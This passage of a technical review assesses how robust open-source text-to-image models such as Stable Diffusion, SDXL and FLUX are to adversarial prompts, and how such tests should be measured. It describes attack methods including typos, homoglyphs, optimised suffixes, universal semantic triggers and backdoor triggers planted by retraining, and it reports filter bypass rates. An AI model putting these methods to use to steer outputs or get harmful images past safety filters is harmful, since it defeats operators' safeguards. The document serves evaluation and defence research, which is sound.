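# Robustness of open-source text-to-image models to adversarial prompts: a comparative vulnerability assessment

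## How a text-to-image model reads a prompt, and what makes a prompt adversarial

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps, guided by the prompt at every step, until an image is left. Some, like Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, run only on their owners' machines. Others are open-source in the loose sense common in this field, meaning that anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and run them, whatever the licence terms. The best known of these is Stable Diffusion, which came out in 2022. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), reports that it gained more than ten million users in two months.

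The survey distinguishes robustness from safety, either of which a text-to-image model may lack. A robust model still draws what the prompt means when the wording varies, while a safe model is not easily used to make violent, sexual or otherwise malicious images. An adversarial prompt is written or altered to defeat one of these properties, so that the image departs from what the prompt describes or from what the operator allows. A few meaningless letters can be enough to do this, and the explanation begins with how the model turns a prompt into an image.

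### From prompt to picture

When a user gives Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "a lighthouse on a rocky coast", the tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece, or token, with its number on the list. Stable Diffusion uses the tokeniser of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links text and images. CLIP's list comes from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of pieces that most often occurs together in a large body of text. Common words end up as single tokens, but a rare or misspelt word has no entry of its own, so the tokeniser builds it from fragments that may also occur in unrelated words.

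The text encoder, here the text half of CLIP, then turns the numbers into vectors. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet, pulling the vectors of matching captions and images together and pushing the others apart. Stable Diffusion's developers used the pretrained encoder and kept its weights fixed, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group behind the first releases. Any odd associations CLIP had learned therefore carried over to Stable Diffusion. The encoder returns one vector per token, and each vector also depends on the tokens before it, so a stray syllable before the word "lighthouse" can change how the model treats that word, as well as having an effect of its own.

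Next comes the denoising network, in this model a type called a U-Net. It works on a compressed version of the image: for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. The grid starts as pure noise. At every step the network estimates the noise and a small routine called the scheduler takes some of it away. The prompt enters by cross-attention:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

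Q comes from the current noisy image, K and V come from the prompt's vectors, and d is the dimension of the vectors being compared. For each region of the image, the network computes how relevant each token is, then mixes in information from each token in proportion to its relevance. The formula is the same for every token, whether or not the token is meaningful.

A further step, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the effect of the text. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt's vectors c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

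ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)], with α greater than 1

Here z is the noisy grid and ε is the estimate. CompVis's sample code sets α to 7.5. Guidance makes pictures follow their prompts more closely, but it also multiplies any difference that a nonsense word causes.

After the last step, the image decoder expands the grid into pixels, producing the picture of the lighthouse. The released package also includes a safety filter that checks the finished picture and withholds it if it looks explicit.

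CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the model's download page, keeps these parts in separate folders. Four of them hold learned weights: the text encoder, the U-Net, the autoencoder that includes the image decoder, and the safety filter, whose weights CompVis supplies as a 1.22 GB file. The scheduler and the tokeniser have no learned weights. The scheduler consists of settings, and the tokeniser in Narsil's *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, a copy of the same repository, consists of a vocabulary, a table of merges and two small configuration files.

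Because of this packaging, a person who runs the model at home can leave the filter out, so a test of "Stable Diffusion" has to state whether the filter was on. CompVis warns that the model is not fit for products without additional safety mechanisms. Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the FLUX models, goes further. The page for *FLUX.2 [dev]* includes filters for both prompts and images, and the licence requires users to apply filters or review the output by hand, though the weights will run without either.

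The text encoder can be separated from the rest of the model just as easily. Sample code on the FLUX.2 page loads the image-generating part on a home computer without the encoder and fetches the prompt's vectors from a remote server. An attacker can likewise study the encoder without running the rest.

### The encoders in use

Most developers do not train a text encoder of their own. They adopt one that somebody else has already published, and the choice has changed a good deal since 2022:

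| Open-source model | Text encoder | Kind of encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | CLIP ViT-L | trained to match captions with images |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | OpenCLIP ViT-H | trained to match captions with images |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | both trained to match captions with images |
| DeepFloyd IF | T5-XXL | language model trained on text alone |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG and T5-XXL | mixed |
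| FLUX.1 | CLIP ViT-L and T5-XXL | mixed |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Mistral-3, 24 billion parameters | vision-language model |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | vision-language model |
| Z-Image | Qwen3-4B | language model trained on text alone |

The letters L, H and bigG give the size of the image network that each CLIP text encoder was trained with. OpenCLIP is an independent, open reproduction of OpenAI's work that follows the same recipe on public data but has different weights, which the shared name "CLIP" tends to hide. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Universal Semantic Triggers for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, group SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 with version 1.4 as models that use CLIP, while noting that their structures and parameters differ. SDXL contains version 1.4's text encoder and a larger one, according to Stability AI's *SD-XL 1.0-base Model Card*.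 Version 2.1 does not contain version 1.4's encoder, so a nonsense string that works on both has transferred between different sets of encoder weights. This is a stronger result than success on two models that share a text encoder.

Still, models often share text encoders. Four of the nine entries use CLIP ViT-L, and sharing continues with newer encoders. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with the same Qwen2.5-VL encoder as Qwen-Image. One search against a popular encoder therefore yields candidate prompts for every model built on it. The candidates still need to be tested on each model, because the models do not all use their encoders' outputs in the same way. SDXL concatenates vectors from the second-to-last layer of each of its encoders, while FLUX.2 stacks the outputs of several intermediate layers, according to the summary in *Welcome FLUX.2* (Xu, Gu and colleagues).

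The encoders have also become much larger. SDXL's two encoders have 817 million parameters in total, while the one described in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) has 24 billion. Models in the same family can have different encoders, so a tester who writes only "FLUX.2" hasn't identified the encoder, the part that matters most here. The download page for Black Forest Labs' small *FLUX.2-klein-4B* supplies 8.05 GB of encoder weights, far too little to hold 24 billion parameters at the usual 16 bits each.

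When the encoder is a language model, it may receive more than the user's words. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) reports wrapping every prompt in a fixed instruction to describe the image by colour, quantity, shape, texture and so on, and using the encoder's last-layer output as the representation. *i1* (2026) tried the same wrapping on two newer Qwen encoders, keeping only the vectors for the user's part. One score for following detailed prompts rose from 82.29 to 82.82 with the smaller encoder and from 82.07 to 82.41 with the larger. These small gains were on ordinary prompts, so they do not show whether the wrapping makes adversarial prompts less effective. Some models also come with a prompt enhancer, a language model that rewrites the user's text before it reaches the encoder. *Z-Image* (2025) describes one, and FLUX.2 offers one as an option. The enhancer may well repair a typo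 or discard a string of nonsense, so a result obtained with it switched on reflects the enhancer and the image model together.

The denoising network has changed too. Z-Image replaces the U-Net with a transformer of about six billion parameters that processes text and image tokens in a single sequence. The prompt's vectors still condition every denoising step, so an adversarial prompt disrupts the output in much the same way.

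### The hidden vocabulary

The first reports that gibberish could steer these systems concerned DALL-E 2, whose weights OpenAI never released. In June 2022, Daras and Dimakis reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that the garbled lettering the model drew when asked for text could itself work as a prompt. They asked for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then used the nonsense from the picture as prompts. One string produced birds and another often produced insects. When a prompt said the first string was eating the second, the model sometimes drew birds eating insects. They called this a hidden vocabulary.

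They reported that the insect string worked in about half the images, that the bird string sometimes gave flying insects when they asked for a different style, and that other reliable strings were hard to find. They conjectured that the strings were adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, meaning that the encoder maps the nonsense string to a vector close to the one for "bird". They could not check this because they had access only to DALL-E 2's output.

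Two months later, Millière (2022) offered a less dramatic explanation in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*. The tokeniser splits the bird string into fragments, and the opening fragments also begin the Latin names of two bird families. If the model had learned to associate those fragments with birds, there was no secret language, and "vocabulary" was a misleading word. The two explanations are compatible, since shared fragments would be one reason the vectors lie close together.

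Millière then built such words on purpose. One method joins pieces of the words for a thing in several languages, such as the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for "bird", into a new word. The other imitates the look of a class of words. Invented Latin species names produced pictures of organisms, and an invented German place name produced a village. Several words also worked on DALL-E mini, a separate model with a different tokeniser, but others failed, including one made for butterflies that produced mushrooms. Millière suspected that larger models might be more vulnerable because they have learned more such associations, but the evidence was sample images without success rates.

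The third discovery needed only one character. Unicode, the standard that gives each written character a number, contains letters from different scripts that look alike to a reader and are unrelated to a computer. The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A are an example. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, put single look-alike characters into simple prompts for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The pictures moved towards the culture associated with the script: a Greek letter made buildings look more Greek. Struppek and colleagues also gave the effect a number, which neither of the earlier papers had done:

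Relative Bias = average of [S(x̃, z) − S(x, z)] / S(x, z)

Here x is the picture from the clean prompt, x̃ is the picture from the same prompt with the foreign character, z is a sentence that explicitly names the culture, and S is the similarity between a picture and a sentence, as scored by a separate CLIP model. For Stable Diffusion, they used the same random seed for both pictures, and so the same starting noise, because different noise would have caused some of the difference between them. They traced the effect to the text encoder, which Daras and Dimakis had guessed was also responsible for the effect of their strings.

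### Four kinds of test input

In all this early work, people found the strings by hand or by trial and error. Once open-source encoders were available, researchers could use algorithms to search for them. The inputs now used in tests fall into four kinds.

The mildest adversarial prompts contain typos, as in "A lighthuose on a rocky coast", look-alike letters or sound-alike spellings. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that finds the key words in a prompt, tries such changes on them, and keeps the ones that change the images most. The attack needs only the model's output. Because honest users often misspell words, these prompts test everyday reliability as much as resistance to attack. Their effect also depends heavily on the tokeniser. LongCat-Image, for example, reads text inside quotation marks character by character, so the same typo may have a different effect inside the marks than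 outside them.

An adversarial suffix is optimised text at the end of one particular prompt. In an attack that the survey reviews, five characters of nonsense follow the prompt, and the search looks for the five that make the encoder's vector for the whole as unlike the original vector as possible:

minimise cos( E(adversarial prompt), E(clean prompt) )

E is the CLIP text encoder and cos is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point the same way. The search takes little compute because it doesn't need to generate images. If it succeeds, the lighthouse may disappear from the image, but the attack doesn't specify what replaces it. Another method in the survey appends ordinary words instead of gibberish and keeps the prompt grammatical, so a filter that detects gibberish would miss it.

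A universal semantic trigger is a short, seemingly meaningless token sequence that pushes the picture towards one preset theme, whatever prompt it joins. Zhai and colleagues coined the term and write the altered prompt as

X′ = x₁ … xₘ ; t₁ … tₖ ; xₘ₊₁ … xₙ

where the x's are the user's tokens and the t's the trigger, which may stand at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Their harmless themes are snow and oil painting. A snow trigger would put snow on the lighthouse, and the identical trigger would put snow around a dog or a market stall. That generality is the real difference from a suffix, which has to be found afresh for each prompt. It also makes the trigger more useful to an attacker, who can find it once and hand it to others. Zhai and colleagues find theirs by a gradient search on the text encoder alone.

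The last kind is a plainly worded risky request, such as one for a violent scene. Its form is not adversarial, but the other results are hard to interpret without it. If a model produces violent images whenever a prompt plainly requests them, an elaborate string that also produces violence has not bypassed any safeguard. If the model produces none even on request, the cause may be a gap in its training data. Stability AI, for example, filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.1. For a harmless theme such as snow, the equivalent is a prompt that explicitly requests snow, which shows how much snow the model can produce.

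Models also make many mistakes on ordinary prompts. According to its model card, Stable Diffusion has trouble drawing a red cube on top of a blue sphere. Z-Image's developers report that a model that does not know the Chinese dish called squirrel fish may combine a squirrel with a fish. A test that counted such pictures as successful attacks would be measuring ordinary errors instead of vulnerability to adversarial prompts.

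### Other things called triggers

The term "adversarial prompt" is also used for backdoor triggers, which are unrelated. A backdoor trigger works only because someone has tampered with the model's training or weights, and it can be an ordinary word. In *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained models on ten doctored examples. Words such as "cat" or "hand" then produced an image chosen by the attacker, such as a chessboard, more than 90% of the time. Without the trigger word, the models still generated normal images. Dai and colleagues rely on CLIP to prepare the doctored images and say that all modern text-to-image models use it, but FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Z-Image do not use it as their text encoder.

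A universal semantic trigger, by contrast, exploits a model as its developers released it. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classifies small changes to the input under robustness and backdoors under security. The same string can fall into either category. A Cyrillic "o" shifts the style of an untouched model, and an earlier backdoor method used the same letter as its planted signal. Testing the string on a clean copy of the weights shows which it is, because a backdoor trigger loses its planted effect there while a universal trigger still works.

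Hobbyists and studios often fine-tune a model on a handful of pictures to tie one subject or style to a rare activation word, which the download page advertises as the "trigger word". This word is not adversarial, because a user who types it gets what the page promises. It still matters to a tester, because a fine-tuned copy has different weights from the original and may respond to strings that have no effect on the original. An assessment should therefore start from the developer's own release or name the exact copy it used.

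## Choosing the failures, attackers, models and scores for a fair comparison

Two careful teams can test the same model and reach opposite verdicts because they counted different failures or gave the attacker different tools. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine this problem in tests of generative AI, mostly language models. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, so they consider two rates comparable only if both accurately estimate comparable quantities. They therefore want testers to write down, before running anything, what counts as success, which requests the attacker might make and under what conditions. A test of image models needs the same decisions, plus a rule for choosing the models.

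### What counts as a failure

The simplest failure is an image that doesn't match the prompt. For example, a tester adds a typo or a suffix to a prompt for a lighthouse on a rocky coast, and the lighthouse disappears from the image. This kind of failure matters to every user, and software can check for it easily. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers eight image generators, used an object detector to look for the requested objects and a vision-language model to answer questions such as whether the bike was black. Models also make these errors without an attack, so the test needs results on unaltered prompts as well.

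A steered image contains something the attacker chose, such as snow. Steering shows that an attacker can control the model as well as disrupt it, and testers can use a harmless theme in place of one that nobody should generate. The tester has to decide whether the original subject should remain, because a snowy lighthouse and an empty snowfield both match the theme, but only the lighthouse still follows the prompt. A yes-or-no count also doesn't measure how far the image moved, which is why Zhai and colleagues score their triggers with SemSR, a ratio that compares a trigger's effect with the effect of openly asking for the theme.

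Harmful images are the failure operators worry about most and the hardest to define. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts that an earlier study of language models had labelled as violations of a provider's rules on political activity. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Complying with the prompts on such a list doesn't show that a model is unsafe. An image test needs a written policy for each category, and someone has to check that the prompts violate it.

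The labels "targeted" and "untargeted" don't always show which failure a study measured. In the survey of attacks by Zhang and colleagues, an untargeted attack produces a wrong image and a targeted one gets harmful content past safeguards. Xu and colleagues also call an attack targeted when it tries to replace one harmless object with another. They designed their suffixes to produce a particular replacement, but their robust accuracy measures only whether the model still drew what the prompt asked for, so any wrong image counts as a failure.

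The choice of failure can reverse a ranking. In *MMDT*, FLUX had the best robust accuracy of the open-source models, 61.60%, but the highest harmful generation rate of all eight models. A judge model classified 30.6% of its responses to harmful requests as harmful, possibly because a model that follows instructions well also follows harmful ones. The two properties need not conflict, since Nova Canvas, Amazon's hosted model, did best on both, with 62.42% robust accuracy and an 11.7% harmful generation rate.

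Model rankings can reverse even within one kind of failure. In a separate *MMDT* test of drawing accuracy, FLUX had the highest average but came last when the prompt opened with related but misleading text. A single safety score can also hide large differences between kinds of harm. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark of harmful requests, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the PixArt model produced explicit images for 20.8% of the relevant prompts and frightening ones for 94.6%.

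### What the attacker can do

At the bottom of the scale is an honest user who mistypes. Here the tester wants to know how often ordinary mistakes spoil a picture. In *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang and colleagues call this probabilistic robustness and define it for a prompt x roughly as

R(x) = Σ Pr(x′) · 1[x′ gives the same distribution of images as x]

The sum runs over altered prompts x′ that stay close to x in meaning, Pr(x′) is the chance that each one occurs, and the bracket equals 1 if the images stay the same and 0 otherwise. Worst-case robustness concerns the single alteration that does the most damage. Seven of the eight robustness studies that the survey compares measured the worst case. This measure suits a determined attacker, but it exaggerates the trouble an ordinary user will have. The typos in *MMDT* have the same bias, because Xu and colleagues kept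 only altered prompts that had already defeated a surrogate model, which they used to build the attacks before trying them on other models.

The next attacker can only submit prompts and look at the results, like a customer of a hosted service. Each attempt takes time or money, and the provider may close the account, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) records the attacker's knowledge, query budget and access to the target for each attack. The survey is mainly about language models, but the same three items apply unchanged to text-to-image models. A customer may also develop prompts on a local surrogate model and use only a few queries on the real target.

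An attacker who has the text encoder's weights can search using vectors alone, which is much faster than generating an image for each attempt. This access is realistic even when the rest of the model is secret, provided the encoder is public. But the vectors are only a proxy for the image. A string may move the vector a long way and still leave the lighthouse in the picture, so the tester still has to generate images at the end.

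With the whole model, an attacker can optimise the picture directly. One method in the survey of attacks uses an image classifier f and searches for a prompt that solves

maximise L( f(y_adv), label of f(y_clean) )

where y_adv is the picture from the altered prompt, y_clean is the original picture and L is the classifier's error. The search succeeds when the classifier no longer recognises the original subject. It is costly, because every step involves generating an image. Access to the whole model also opens routes that have nothing to do with wording. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes an attack that leaves the prompt alone and searches for a small change to the starting noise that makes the picture fail.

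Anyone who downloads open weights has this complete access. On a hosted service, the provider runs both the model and the safety filter, and the user receives only what the filter lets through. Someone running downloaded weights can leave the filter out, try a prompt ten thousand times unobserved, or retrain the model on new pictures. Developers of open models rely on usage rules instead. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]* lists forbidden uses, and the page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* adds that the company monitors for violations and may ban developers who break its policies repeatedly. These measures may deter people, but they can't stop anyone from running weights they have already downloaded.

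A person who controls the model gains little from a prompt that gets harmful images past the filter, because switching the filter off is easier. The same prompt is a serious problem for a company that hosts the model for others and relies on the filter. A tester should therefore state whether the target is the bare model or a service built around it. Xu and colleagues report bypass rates (the share of harmful prompts that got past each model's filter) of 100% for SDXL and FLUX and 38.8% for Nova Canvas. This in effect compares unguarded weights with a guarded product.

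Bypass rates also don't show whether the resulting images are harmful. When Xu and colleagues rewrote harmful requests to seem innocent, DALL-E 2's filter let through 88.1% of them, up from 61.7% for the plain versions. Yet the harmful generation rate fell from 12.8% to 6.9%. Apparently, the rewritten requests were often too indirect for the model to produce the harmful content, as well as for the filter to detect it.

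### Which models to test

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, hosts over 90,000 text-to-image models, according to KDnuggets' *Best Free Image Generators on Hugging Face Right Now!* (2026). That is too many to test, but a short list can cover a good deal of real use if testers choose the models by a sensible rule. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most downloaded models of all kinds account for 49.6% of downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each.

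The obvious way to choose models is by downloads. In July 2026, *Diffusion*, a Hugging Face collection by the user xychen0335, showed 1.08 million for Z-Image-Turbo, 604,000 for FLUX.1 [dev] and 43,100 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Older models also have high counts. In spring 2026, techfordev's *Text to Image*, a site that copies Hugging Face's figures, listed 2.0 million downloads for SDXL and 1.5 million for Stable Diffusion 1.5, ahead of 1.2 million for Z-Image-Turbo. The site labels these as all-time totals, which would favour older models, so they are only weak evidence of current use. Similar names can also cause errors, since the page for *Z-Image*, the sibling of Z-Image-Turbo, showed just 34,444 downloads in a month.

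A model can be among the most downloaded even though few people build on it. Hobbyists usually customise a model with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes its style or subject. In April 2025, a Hugging Face user posted that FLUX.1 [dev] had reached 10,000 public adapters. Z-Image had 146 in August 2026. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) examined 63,288 image adapters from one large platform and found that 1.4% were based on Z-Image and 1.5% on Qwen-Image.

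Derivatives matter because a weakness in a base model may survive in them, and their downloads are not included in the base model's count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads across all kinds of models on Hugging Face to fine-tuned versions, and another 7% to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) ranks models by their number of direct derivatives and describes the public records that make such counts possible. These records include downloads, likes and creation dates, and a tester can save a copy so that others can repeat the model selection.

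A defensible list for late 2026 would combine the most downloaded models on a stated date with the base models that have the most derivatives, then check that each main kind of text encoder is included. It would use both counts because downloads alone would favour recent releases and derivatives alone would favour models that hobbyists adopted years ago.

### Which settings to fix

Pictures from the same named model can vary with its version and settings, so the tester has to record the model's name, the exact version of the weights, the sampler (the scheduler and its number of steps), the guidance strength, the image size, the seeds, and whether a filter or prompt enhancer was on. The example code for Z-Image uses 50 steps, seed 42 and a guidance strength of 4, while CompVis's code for Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a guidance strength of 7.5.

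Developers' recommended settings are a better main test than identical settings for every model, because most users will start with them. Identical settings can also make the comparison unfair. A guidance strength of 7.5, for example, doesn't have the same effect on models trained in different ways, and it may push one of them far outside its normal range. A smaller second run with other settings can then show whether the ranking depends on the settings.

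Using the same seed for the clean and altered prompts, as Struppek and colleagues did, keeps a change in starting noise from being mistaken for an effect of the wording. The tester should repeat the comparison with several seeds so that the result doesn't depend on one of them. This pairing works only within a model, because the same seed doesn't give Stable Diffusion and FLUX comparable starting noise.

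### What the scores mean

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that produce the chosen failure. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the name is misleading because most studies count the goals an attacker reached, not the attempts that worked. An attacker who tries twenty suffixes on one prompt and succeeds once scores 100% if the study counts goals, but 5% if it counts attempts.

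For wrong images there are two further basic scores. Benign accuracy, B, is the share of unaltered prompts that the model draws correctly. Robust accuracy, R, is the share of adversarial prompts that it still draws correctly. The damage is the difference between them, in either of two forms:

absolute drop = B − R

relative drop = (B − R) / B

In *MMDT*, FLUX's accuracy fell from 77.02% to 61.60%, while that of Dreamlike, an older open-source model, fell from 63.33% to 48.70%. Dreamlike had the smaller absolute drop, 14.6 points against about 15.4, but it lost 23% of its correct pictures and FLUX lost 20%, so the relative drop reverses the ranking. The absolute drop favors weak models because they have less accuracy to lose.

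If the alterations never turn a wrong picture into a right one, the relative drop equals the attack success rate among prompts that the model drew correctly before they were altered. Someone choosing a model for everyday work may still care more about robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures that come out right under attack, whatever caused the others to fail.

A model's average score also depends on how much each type of prompt counts. Nova Canvas narrowly beat FLUX in overall robust accuracy, but nearly half of the 2,848 adversarial prompts concerned spatial relations, at which Nova Canvas was better. If objects, attributes and spatial relations each counted for a third, FLUX would lead by 66.8% to 65.5%. Neither weighting is wrong, but for a shop that wants pictures of single products, the object scores are much more useful than either average.

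### Repeated tries, small samples and imperfect judges

Suppose that an adversarial prompt has a probability p of spoiling each image, independently of the others. The chance that it spoils at least one of k images is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2, the success rate is 20% for one image per prompt and 59% for four. If another laboratory tests a much weaker model, with p = 0.5, but generates only one image per prompt, it will report 50%. A reader comparing this with the 59% in the first paper will wrongly conclude that the weaker model is more robust.

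The formula can't always convert one rate to the other, because p can vary between prompts. If half the prompts have p = 0.4 and the other half never work, the average is still 0.2, but the four-image rate is 44% instead of 59%. To convert between the two, the reader needs the results for each prompt. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* uses two images per prompt and counts a success if its judge classifies either one as risky, so its "risk ratio" isn't directly comparable with per-image rates.

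Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper on attacking language models reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its own method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. With 392 tries, an attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time. The same researchers also gave the language model Llama 2 unaltered harmful requests, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An attack should have to beat this kind of repetition, so an image test should give the unaltered prompt as many seeds as the altered one.

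Small samples cause a different problem. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 randomly chosen prompts, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 · √(0.6 · 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096

or about 10 points, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 50% to 70%. With 1,000 prompts the margin shrinks to 3 points. Generating ten images for each of the original 100 prompts doesn't achieve the same thing, since images from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

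Comparing two models on separate sets of prompts is even harder. If one fails on 60 of 100 prompts and the other on 50 of another 100, the margin on the difference is about 14 points, which is larger than the 10-point gap. Giving both models the same prompts reduces this margin, because the tester can ignore every prompt on which the models agree. Suppose only the first model fails on 14 prompts and only the second fails on 4. The gap is still 10 points, but its margin is now about 8. Nova Canvas's 0.8-point lead over FLUX is a tie, since each score has a margin of nearly 2 points even with 2,848 prompts.

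Nor do more prompts cure a judge that makes mistakes. Let a be the true rate of harmful images. The expected measured rate is

measured rate = (true positive rate · a) + (false positive rate · (1 − a))

If 20 of 1,000 images are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful images and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 18 harmful images and 49 harmless ones. The measured rate of harm is then 6.7%, although the true rate is 2%. If 600 of the images were harmful, the measured rate would be 56%, slightly below the true 60%. False alarms matter most when harm is rare, a point that *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes about labelling online content. Scores from an automatic detector alone can therefore overstate the risk of a well-guarded service.

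People can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard formula:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the true positive rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. In the example, (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) recovers the true rate of 2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unreliable when the judge is poor. At a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 55%, the denominator is 0.15, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate changes the corrected rate by almost seven points.

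A single accuracy figure, such as the 91.8% that *T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports for its judge, doesn't give these two rates, which may also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. A judge that is accurate on photographs might easily do worse on a model that tends to produce cartoons. People should therefore check a sample of images from every model in the ranking.

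### Reading a published ranking

The way prompts are selected can bias a comparison. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* ran its candidate prompts through Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, discarded those whose images lacked the intended risky content, and then ranked eight models, including these two. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest risk ratio (92.3%), followed by HiDream (90.3%) and FLUX (88.9%). The filtering favoured prompts that work on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, so it probably raised their scores relative to the others. It can't explain the whole order, because HiDream came second without being used in the filtering.

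The judge may add to the bias because it looked for specific risky elements that people had noted in the images from the filtering stage, and another model might express the same request in a different but equally harmful way. *MMDT* avoids the most direct form of this bias because Xu and colleagues built and filtered their adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenDalle, none of which appears in their ranking of robust accuracy. Prompts that defeat those three may still work better against closely related models than against models with a different design.

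A reader can check any ranking with a few questions:

- Did the testers count wrong images, steered images or harmful ones, and did they define the failure before judging?
- What could the attacker see and change, and how many tries did each prompt get?
- Which exact weights, sampler, guidance strength and seeds did they use, and was a filter or prompt enhancer on?
- Did anyone build or select the prompts using one of the ranked models, or a close relative of one?
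- How many images did each prompt produce, and did one failure among them count as a success for the attack?
- How did each model do on unaltered prompts with the same number of images?
- Are the gaps between models larger than their margins of error?
- Did people check the judge's false positives and misses separately for each model?

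## What universal triggers do to Stable Diffusion, SDXL and other models

The claim that mainstream open-source models are vulnerable to universal semantic triggers rests on one study, which Zhai and colleagues released in February 2024. They measured the effect only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Four seemingly meaningless tokens shifted its images most of the way toward a theme, and in one case as far as explicitly requesting the theme did. The evidence is much weaker for SDXL, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and an older latent diffusion model, for which the study provides only example images.

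### Replacing a label with a sentence

The idea of universal triggers came from work on text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short token sequences that would push a language system towards a chosen answer, whatever text came with them. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also pointed out that an attacker doesn't need access to the target's weights to use such a trigger.

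A classifier outputs a label, so the search for a trigger can reward the wrong label. An image model has no label for "snowy", and generating pictures to check at every step would be slow, so Zhai and colleagues used a sentence as the goal. For each caption in their search set, they wrote a second version that names the theme explicitly. For the snow theme, they put "snowy winter" in front of "A man helps a woman on a bike". For themes that concern people, they added descriptive words next to words like "man" and "woman", and for a public figure they replaced the person in the caption with the figure's name.

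Let X′ᵢ be the i-th caption with the trigger inserted, X̂ᵢ the version that names the theme, and E the text encoder. The search tries to minimise

L = Σ [1 − cos(E(X′ᵢ), E(X̂ᵢ))]

where the sum runs over a batch of captions. A caption adds nothing to the loss if the encoder gives both versions vectors that point the same way. A good snow trigger is therefore a piece of nonsense that the encoder treats like the words "snowy winter". Because the explicit version keeps the rest of the caption, a trigger that adds snow but loses the man and the bike is a worse solution. And because one trigger has to work for every caption in the sum, the search can't exploit a quirk of a single prompt, as a search for an adversarial suffix can.

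Tokens come from a fixed list, so the search can't adjust them gradually. It starts from random tokens, calculates how small changes to their input vectors would affect the loss, and uses this to estimate which replacements from the list would help most. It then swaps those in and moves to the next batch of captions. This closely follows the procedure of Wallace and colleagues. Because the estimates are rough and the search can get stuck, Zhai and colleagues went through their 1,000 captions 20 times in batches of 32, a little over 600 batches in total, and kept the trigger with the lowest total loss. The search generates no images. They also tried two more elaborate search methods, which brought no significant improvement.

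Without a filter, the search would probably just return "snow", so Zhai and colleagues removed words associated with each theme, using an online list of related words. Such lists miss some related words. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, ran a similar search for suffixes that replace one object with another. They had removed the twenty tokens closest to the target, yet the suffixes often still contained related words, such as the name of a car maker when the target was a car. In another case, the four words had nothing to do with birds and none produced a bird alone, but together they did. Only suffixes like this one are really a hidden vocabulary, since those containing related words are roundabout descriptions that a longer list of blocked words might catch. Zhai and colleagues had people judge the images but not the triggers, so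 it is unclear how many of their triggers a reader would find meaningless.

### How SemSR works

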